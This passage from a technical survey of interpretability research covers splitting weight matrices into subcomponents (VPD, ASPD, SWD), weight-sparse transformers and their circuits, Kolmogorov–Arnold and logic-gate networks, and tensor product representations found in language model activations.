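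The researchers then repeated the search without testing random or adversarial strengths. Only six subcomponents remained, nearly all of them from the two pathways, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The full model gives "her" a lower probability, which suggests that the six subcomponents leave something out. When an adversary varied the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With the 150-subcomponent graph, it fell only to 0.443.

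The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but only if nothing else in the model promotes a different word. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same weakness probably affects many published circuits, which come from searches that switch off everything outside the circuit at once.

The paper doesn't try to explain the other 144 subcomponents. Even in the two main pathways, one of the subcomponents that respond to "princess" has an unclear role because it is also active in scientific texts.

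The corresponding search for "The prince lost his crown" finds six subcomponents that are less specific to gender. Running the princess sentence through them produces "his", which suggests that "his" is the model's default.

### Editing emoticons

If a subcomponent has one clear job, changing its output should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

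The edit leaves the read direction v alone and replaces the write direction u:

W′ = W + (u′ − u) · vᵀ

The new direction u′ is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", multiplied by an adjustable factor and with its sign reversed because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. The edited model predicted "o" after the first character of an emoticon.

For comparison, the researchers trained adapters to make the same change in the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. They compared side effects at equal success, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on all other text:

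| Adapter trained on | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on all other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger |
| 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

Ordinary training therefore edited the model better when it had enough examples. The manual edit needed no examples of the desired behaviour, but it required the decomposition, which took 400,000 training steps. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find emoticons in the training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents deal only with emoticons, so they call the case cherry-picked. They think manual editing is most promising when labelled examples are hard to get or people need to understand the edit.

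### Parts without a program

A list of subcomponents, even with accurate labels, doesn't explain how the model computes its output. In the exclusive-or network, the first matrix is one subcomponent, which reads x1 + x2 and writes it to both hidden units. The second matrix is another, which reads h1 − 2·h2 and writes the answer. This decomposition is perfect and both parts have clear roles, but neither part shows that the network computes exclusive-or. That function depends on the step between them, where both hidden units apply a ReLU to the same sum, but one adds a bias of −1 first.

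The same gap appears in every MLP layer of the language model. A subcomponent of the layer's second matrix takes the activations of many neurons as input, and each neuron applies a non-linear function to a mixture of subcomponents from the first matrix. An attribution graph shows how strongly two subcomponents are connected on one prompt, but it doesn't give the rule that connects input to output, so nobody can run the graph in place of the model.

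These rules might be manageable. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network performs better when unrelated circuits don't disturb each other, so most pairs of subcomponents should interact little. They roughly measured how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. They describe the measurement as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how much an interaction matters for the output.

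It is also unclear whether there is one correct list of parts. The researchers ran VPD five times from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to the closest one in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The read and write directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5, but the features of ordinary transcoders reached 0.81 for single layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Méloux and colleagues similarly found many valid explanations for exclusive-or.

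### Using activations to settle the split

VPD evaluates a subcomponent by its effect on the model's final output, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass through many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduces Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which instead measures the error directly at the matrix. ASPD also ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations.

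ASPD trains the subcomponents together with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. Each subcomponent is on exactly when the autoencoder feature with the same number is active. The sum of the active subcomponents' outputs has to match the original matrix's output. On average, 32 subcomponents are active at each position. The matrix that multiplies by 1.5 could still be split in many ways, but a split whose subcomponents line up with common features would now have an advantage.

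Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, using the intruder test with a 20% chance of guessing correctly:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder applied to the same matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also edited the matrices by subtracting the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as specific to the feature as removing random subcomponents, while VPD's were no better than random. A transcoder again did well without ASPD's added complexity, with edits 2.5 times as specific as random removal.

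VPD's poor results on the larger models may be partly due to its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues say that several settings need tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models. They did try ignoring low importances, but VPD's scores on the larger models stayed close to chance.

ASPD's better scores also come with weaker guarantees. Its subcomponents don't have to add up to the original matrix, and training doesn't include a check on whether the inactive ones could be left on. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because including them gave mixed or worse results. ASPD therefore lacks VPD's protection against lookup tables and needlessly narrow parts.

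ASPD also split the attention and MLP matrices of the whole GPT-2 small model into 442,368 subcomponents. These were then checked against a circuit that researchers had already described, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". ASPD found subcomponents for several known steps, including one that detects repeated names. Removing a query and key subcomponent from a later attention head suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit depends on. Some subcomponents were too general. For example, one responded to any token after a name, while the known circuit responds to the token after "John".

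### Parts with few connections

Yan and colleagues' sparse weight decomposition (SWD), from August 2026, makes the parts simple in a different sense. It approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A · B

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, is a subcomponent (in the paper's notation, inputs multiply the matrix from the left). Each subcomponent reads from only a few coordinates and writes to only a few, whereas a VPD subcomponent usually reads from and writes to all of them. There is no importance network, and every subcomponent is always on.

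For one matrix of GPT-2 small, SWD reached a low error with a few thousand tokens of text, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. Circuits made of SWD's subcomponents also needed fewer connections to do the same tasks at the same accuracy. The two exact splits of this matrix mentioned earlier needed more connections than SWD, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not just from splitting the matrix. Yan and colleagues got similar results for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

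SWD can also work from the weights alone, without any text. With 75% fewer non-zero numbers than the original matrix, this version had an error of 37% in the weights, compared with 42% for the version fitted to activations, but it increased the model's loss more. Small errors in the weights can matter a lot if they lie in directions that are common in the model's activations.

Errors also accumulate when the method replaces every attention and MLP matrix. Doing this to GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero numbers reduced the loss to 3.44, but the final parts therefore describe a retrained version of GPT-2 small rather than the original.

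A subcomponent with few connections is shorter to write down, but not necessarily easier to understand. Many of the connections lead to single coordinates of the residual stream, which are hard to interpret because of superposition. Yan and colleagues inspected six highly ranked subcomponents from a circuit for comparing numbers and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

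The three methods make quite different demands on their parts:

| | VPD | ASPD | SWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts add up to the weights? | Yes, with the remainder | Not required | Approximately |
| What selects the parts for an input? | A separate transformer | The active features | Nothing, all are on |
| Does training test removal in any combination? | Yes, by sampling | No | No |
| Largest model split as a whole | 67 million parameters | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small |
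| Largest model with one matrix split | – | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |

None of them supplies the missing rules for the nonlinearities. ASPD ranks connections between subcomponents by how often they are active together and how well one's write direction matches the other's read direction, which again gives a connection's strength but not its rule. Yan and colleagues measured the interactions in GPT-2 small directly. The subcomponents that read the neurons' activations contributed almost independently of each other, but those that feed the neurons interacted more broadly, so studying them one at a time doesn't reveal their joint effect.

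## Training networks so that their weights can be read

The methods for splitting weight matrices all start from a finished network, whose training did not favor readable parts. The alternative is to constrain training so that the weights come out close to a symbolic structure. This produces a different network, which usually performs worse or needs more compute.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformer language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

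After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another.

The earlier example of superposition shows why zero weights should help. To hold three features in two dimensions, the network needed directions with five non-zero coordinates in total, and these produced six interference weights. In three dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension, so three non-zero coordinates are enough and the interference disappears. Gao and colleagues likewise widen a model while keeping its number of non-zero weights fixed.

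One part of the model stays dense, a table with a score for every pair of adjacent tokens, about 4.2 million in all. Because of this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. A reader can look up each entry by its two tokens.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The edges are the non-zero weights between them. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node, rewarding correct answers and penalizing each node that stayed on. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the training data.

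The sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits still did their tasks when the researchers switched off the rest of the model, and the model did much worse when they switched off only the circuits.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one. The model's tokens combine each quote with a bracket, so it sees (" or (' at the start of the string and has to answer with ") or '). The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Together with OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a less technical account, the paper makes it possible to follow every step:

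1. The opening token writes to the residual stream, which has separate channels for single and double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One, the detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, the classifier, is positive for (" and negative for ('.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string.
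4. A positive value makes ") more likely, and a negative one makes ') more likely.

The circuit finds the opening quote and copies its type. To check that the query is constant, the researchers replaced it with a fixed number and ran the model on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so treating the query as constant is nearly right even outside the task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them.

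Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. But two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while among 40 they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered also uses averages of this kind, but it avoids the problem by comparing them with the opening marker's share of the tokens.

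Each of these circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### When pruning invents a circuit

A small circuit that does a task may not be how the model does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons. But Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she", which the model really does, had about 10 nodes.

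Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that used only the shortcut.

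Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. The six subcomponents that seemed to explain "her" after "The princess lost" had the same weakness. In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended the same remedy, random or adversarial removal. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends using after-the-fact methods to stress-test models designed to be readable.

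### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a weight matters across all the text a model handles. They removed one MLP weight at a time and collected the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 small Python functions, each meant to identify those places from the tokens alone.

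Let L be the model's normal loss and L_off its loss without the weight. L_in is the loss when the weight is present only where the description applies, and L_out the loss when it is present only everywhere else. The two checks are

recovery = (L_off − L_in) / (L_off − L)
inverse = (L_off − L_out) / (L_off − L)

A description passes if recovery is at least 75% and inverse is at most 25%. For example, removing one weight from the OpenAI model changed the loss by 0.00042 nats. The description "the token is *import* or *from*" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so the weight affects the loss almost only at those two words.

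The description "any token" would also pass both checks, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a description to apply to at most half of all positions. This limit matters because the two checks overlap a good deal. If a weight affects only the prediction at its own position, recovery and inverse must sum to 100%, and in three examples from the paper they sum to between 98% and 106%.

They tested the best description for each weight on text that had played no part in writing it:

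| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training clearly helps, since the two story models have the same architecture and differ in sparsity, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models do have one. The percentages change by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, though the ranking of the four models stays the same.

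The numbers may be low partly because of the kind of description allowed. Most of the functions use one token and perhaps its neighbours, so they can't express "inside an open string" or "refers to a person". A description that passes also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does there or why it has that value.

### What the zeros cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second for block multiplication and about 60 trillion for everything else. They conclude that networks with scattered zeros will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. In *The difference between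 activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost", but values weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and large language models have billions.

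### Networks with formulas on their edges

Sparse training keeps the usual parts of a network and removes most of the connections. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have different parts. Each edge applies a learned curve instead of multiplying by a weight, and the unit at the end only adds up the results:

y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

The curves are usually splines, smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. Each has a single input, so a person can plot it and try to recognize it. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, give the example y = sin(x₁) + x₂². A KAN can learn this with two edges whose curves look like a sine wave and a parabola. Replacing those curves with sin(x₁) and x₂² turns the network into the equation.

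Exclusive-or needs a second layer. One unit adds the inputs to get s = x₁ + x₂, and the next edge needs a curve that is 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 1 and 0 at s = 2. Choosing a formula for that curve is harder because both 2s − s² and sin(πs/2) fit the three points exactly, but at s = 3 they give −3 and −1.

Sovrano and colleagues chose from 25 kinds of formula with adjustable constants, so several often fit a curve about equally well. The standard method picks the best fit for each edge separately, and small differences in training can change the choice. Their alternative puts each candidate into the network, briefly retrains the whole network, and keeps the candidate with the lowest overall error. On ten equations from physics, it had the lowest typical error for seven. In one case the median error fell from 9.49 to 0.02. For the other three, choosing edge by edge worked best, provided the network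 used a different type of curve instead of splines.

Sometimes no short formula fits the curves a KAN has learned. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) fitted sin(x)/x with a KAN that can also multiply, so it could have built the function from sin(x) and 1/x. The network learned the function accurately, but none of its curves matched a short formula. Bagrow and Bongard therefore give each edge a set of candidate formulas alongside the spline during training, and penalize every term that remains.

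With their method, formulas of up to three terms could closely match 70% of the active edges on power plant data, up from 0%, and predictions became slightly more accurate. For concrete strength, the method reduced the number of curves from 448 to 61 but made predictions slightly worse. Sixty-one simple curves feeding into each other can still make a very long equation, and Bagrow and Bongard point out that their measure covers only individual edges.

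*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds that KANs take more compute to train than ordinary MLPs and that nobody has convincingly shown them working at the scale of large language models.

### Networks made of logic gates

Logic-gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, become Boolean circuits once training is over. Each unit has two inputs, and there are 16 possible gates for two inputs of 0 or 1. Training can't adjust a choice between gates gradually, so each gate gets a formula that also works for numbers in between:

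- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- exactly one of a and b: a + b − 2ab

A unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 formulas while training adjusts the weights. With equal weights, the output is 0.5 for every pair of 0/1 inputs. Suppose that training on exclusive-or moves 90% of the weight to "exactly one" and 10% to "or". The unit then outputs 0.1 for (1,1) and the correct answer for the other three pairs. Keeping only the gate with the largest weight removes the error and leaves a single exclusive-or gate. The Discrete Transformer's code for the same task also amounted to this formula, but a search after training found it.

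Nobody has to translate the finished network into logic, which avoids the problem that Shi and colleagues had with precise weights. But an exact circuit can still be far too large to read. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues reported a network that used 61 million gates, none of them named, to sort small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. The design's main attraction is speed, and Barez and colleagues don't include it among the five readable designs they compare.

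### Learning about the model in use

People mostly use dense models, so a readable sparse model is of limited help to them unless the two work alike. There is some evidence that they do. Reading the sparse model's circuit revealed that it would make mistakes on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability made mistakes on the same lists. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly. But as with recovered programs, similar mistakes don't prove that two models use the same mechanism.

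Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect a sparse model directly to a dense one, with what they call bridges. They train the sparse model alongside the finished dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, one small network translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards hybrids, in which one model computes the earlier layers and the other computes the rest, for matching the dense model's predictions.

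A person can then make a change in the sparse model and transfer it to the dense one. The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote. When they translated this change and added it to the dense model's activations, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. They also made the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" more like one ending in "while True", which needs a colon, but this worked less well.

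The dense model had only four layers. Because the bridges connect activations rather than weights, the tests show that a named channel in the sparse model has a counterpart in the dense one, but not that the dense weights compute it the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by building bridged models for narrow subjects such as deception. In a comment on leogao's forum post about the paper (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

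Special training is also less necessary if dense models are more readable than people thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This agrees with the work at Goodfire, and it means researchers can study the model in use without building a second one.

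Another option is to use the readable model itself. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for this purpose. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe labelling more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 named concepts and training the model to route its predictions through them. Each concept is a direction, and the score for a possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its contribution.

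Steerling-8B scores on average within about 10% of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller models, the penalty for adding the concepts stayed roughly constant as computing power grew a thousandfold. That penalty is far smaller than the one for weight sparsity, but the concepts also constrain the model much less. They sit between the main transformer and the final matrix, and the part that handles them makes up 4% of the parameters. A user can see that a concept contributed to a word, but the computation that activated the concept is still in billions of ordinary dense weights.

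## Whether activations already contain symbol structures

Most methods so far look for symbolic structure in the weights or in the computation they carry out. But training might also produce symbol structures in the activations, in a form that isn't immediately recognizable. For example, after processing "cats chase dogs", a network might hold the equivalent of a sentence diagram that marks cats as the subject and dogs as the object. Cognitive scientists debated this possibility long before language models existed.

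### The argument from systematic thought

In the 1980s, many psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach they called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that this was the wrong kind of theory. Their premise was that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. They thought the best explanation was that thoughts have parts and a structure, as sentences do, so a mind that can build one of these thoughts has what it needs to build the other. A network doesn't have to work this way, since it could have a separate unit for each thought, with nothing in common between them.

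Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a structured symbol system out of network units, but then the network would only implement the symbol system, and the theory of thinking would still be about the symbols. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one.

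Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already built networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the main disagreement. That still leaves the objection that such networks merely implement symbolic programs. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, agreed that a network which merely implemented a symbolic program would gain little, because it would be just as brittle as the program. He proposed a middle position, in which a network's activations could have a useful symbolic description while its processing consisted of many soft constraints acting at once instead of rules applied one after another.

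### Binding words to positions

For this to work, a list of numbers has to record which word is in which position. Adding up one vector per word, as in the simplest picture of features as directions, doesn't do this. Suppose the vectors are

cats = (3, 1), chase = (0, 1), dogs = (1, 2)

Their sum is (4, 4), both for "cats chase dogs" and for "dogs chase cats".

Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, also has a vector for each position. The words are the fillers and the positions are the roles. In this example, the roles are

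subject = (1, 1, 0), verb = (0, 1, 1), object = (1, 0, 1)

To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is a matrix, the outer product, written with the symbol ⊗. The matrices for all the pairs then add up to the representation of the sentence:

```
cats ⊗ subject    chase ⊗ verb    dogs ⊗ object    cats chase dogs

 | 3  3  0 |       | 0  0  0 |      | 1  0  1 |       | 4  3  1 |
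 | 1  1  0 |   +   | 0  1  1 |  +   | 2  0  2 |   =   | 3  2  3 |
```

The same procedure gives a different matrix for "dogs chase cats":

```
 | 4  1  3 |
 | 3  3  2 |
```

Multiplying a sentence matrix by a suitable vector recovers the filler of one role, a step called unbinding. For the subject, the vector is (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other two roles. The first row of the "cats chase dogs" matrix gives (4 + 3 − 1)/2 = 3 and the second gives (3 + 2 − 3)/2 = 1, so the result is (3, 1), the vector for cats. The other matrix gives (1, 2), the vector for dogs. Unbinding is exact when no role vector is a linear combination of the others, and it can still work approximately otherwise.

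The first column of these matrices mixes contributions from the subject and the object, and no single number in the matrices comes from the subject alone. If the roles were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each word would have its own column. Smolensky's method includes that arrangement as a special case.

A network could also avoid binding by using separate directions for "cats as subject", "cats as object", and so on. With 10,000 words and 100 roles, it would need a million directions. A tensor product representation needs only 10,100 vectors, and a word's vector is the same in every role.

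### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone designing them in. Smolensky is one of the four researchers. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's activations E by

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b that bring the result closest to E. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the structure, so E can contain it even if E's individual numbers look meaningless.

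One of the networks reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns a list into 64 activations, and its decoder produces the reversed list from them. After fitting the formula, McCoy and colleagues gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's and counted how often it still produced the whole reversed list correctly.

The decoder's accuracy depended on the roles. When each letter's role combined its position from the left with its position from the right, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks trained on this task. Accuracy was nearly as high with position from the right alone but poor with position from the left alone, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. It was also poor when every letter had the same role, which amounts to plain addition.

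The researchers repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving). Two-sided positions gave an average accuracy of 97.3% for one combination of design and task, and over 99% for the other eleven.

The researchers then studied seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They looked at the activations on the full stop after a sentence, the first position that could hold information about the whole sentence. These models have no decoder that recovers a sentence from a single full stop's activations, so the researchers trained one. The decoder made no mistakes on sentences like "The spy helped the poet" when it received the formula's output instead of the real activations.

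With more complicated sentences, the decoder did better on the formula's output than on the real activations. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 96% on the formula's output and 71% on the activations. McCoy and colleagues think the formula provides a clean version of a structure that the model realizes imperfectly. They see this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. However, the formula also has an advantage, because the researchers calculate its output from the correct words and positions, some of which the real activations may have lost.

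### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

A newly trained decoder can't show that a language model itself uses the structure. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues therefore used the model itself as the decoder. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting an English sentence in three ways (as a passive, in the present tense or as a question). Before GPT-OSS wrote its answer, they replaced its activations in all 25 layers for every token of the problem, leaving only the fixed instructions and examples before the problem unchanged.

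The best formula assumed that each token carries information about itself and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activations on "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role would combine the grammatical positions of the two tokens involved.

On its own activations, GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and over 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks. With the formula, its average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of these results, and the largest gap was in arithmetic. The scores count correct answers, so they don't show whether the formula also reproduces the model's mistakes. This matters most for syllogisms, which GPT-OSS gets wrong about a quarter of the time.

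### Moving an adjective

If the activations really are sums of bindings, a person should be able to change one part of a sentence by subtracting one binding and adding another. This edit moves "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from the doctor to the lawyer:

E − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS, other tokens also carry information about "clever", so the researchers make a corresponding change in each.

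In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, such as "who surprised the gardener", worked 96% of the time, even though one verb in the answer sometimes has to change from singular to plural. The success rate averaged 90.3% over all 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks. When the researchers changed only the activations on the edited word, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word failed much more often. Information about a word's position therefore seems to be more spread out than information about the word itself.

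An edit like this might only change a word's place in the sequence, without affecting grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only the sequence mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. With sentences of this kind, the edit meant for a sentence always worked, and the edit meant for the other never did. With relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time, so grammar isn't the whole explanation there.

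### Pairs the formula has never met

A formula with so many adjustable numbers might impose a structure on activations that don't have it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, show that this risk is real. They studied a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in its activations, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, own piece, opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues replaced these with a tensor product probe, which has one vector for each square and one for each state. It read the board with 99% accuracy using just over half as many numbers.

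But the probe was also 99% accurate on made-up activations, in which every pair of a square and a state had its own random vector. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network composes its representations from shared parts. The square vectors were more informative, because in the Othello network about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than with the random activations. Even so, Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself uses tensor products.

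McCoy and colleagues address the same problem by leaving some pairs out when they fit the formula. For example, they fit it without any list that has C in third place, then test it on lists that do. If a network had an unrelated direction for every pair, the formula could not predict the missing ones. At best, the decoder could place the letters it recognized and put the others in the remaining places at random. With n unseen pairs, that would be correct one time in n!, or one time in six for three pairs.

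They tried the test on two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One used tensor products, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. The formula fitted both encoders well on familiar pairs. On unseen pairs, it still fitted the tensor product encoder but failed completely on the other.

Nearly all the trained networks passed. In a trial with two unseen pairs, where guessing would give 50%, the formula for GPT-OSS was 94% accurate on syllogisms and about 100% accurate on code and the three language tasks, but 43% accurate on arithmetic. These results came from a version of the method that penalizes large filler and role vectors, which discourages storing each pair separately. For the full stops in three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The random encoder shows that the penalty can't create regularities that aren't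 there, but the formula doesn't reliably capture existing ones without it.

This tests whether the formula can handle new pairs, but the networks themselves may not be able to. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network might learn well-structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. Such a network would still lack systematic thought in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which includes the ability to think new combinations.

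### Chosen roles and tidy tasks

The researchers choose the roles, so they may find a structure only because they looked for it. But a choice of roles can fail, as it did when they counted positions from the wrong end. More roles don't guarantee success either. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729 possible roles, but for copying, reversing and interleaving, this scheme always did worse than two-sided positions, which give only 21.

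A good fit doesn't show which roles the network uses. Roles that give a symbol's position from both ends can fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula can ignore the position from the right. Several other ways of encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the formula, so a good fit can't distinguish between them. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to show that some structure of this general kind is present.

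The tasks are a more serious limitation. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do every one perfectly. They chose such tasks because the relevant fillers and roles are fairly obvious, which let them concentrate on how the networks encode them. One of their results suggests that structure depends on what the task requires. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, so that the original order didn't matter, a formula with the same role for every letter worked fairly well. Ordinary language is only partly systematic, and it isn't clear what the roles would be in recognizing a badly written 9.

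### From activations to weights

McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow. GPT-OSS has to infer from the text that "clever" describes the doctor, but the formula gets this from a parser the researchers wrote, so the weights that normally do it remain unexplained. The formula also doesn't replace the weights that use the structure. For the problem 7 + −6 * 3, it provides the numbers and their positions, and GPT-OSS's own weights compute −11 from them.

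The formula isn't a compressed version of the encoder weights it replaces. In the network that reverses letters, W alone contains 25,600 numbers, while the encoder has about 15,000.

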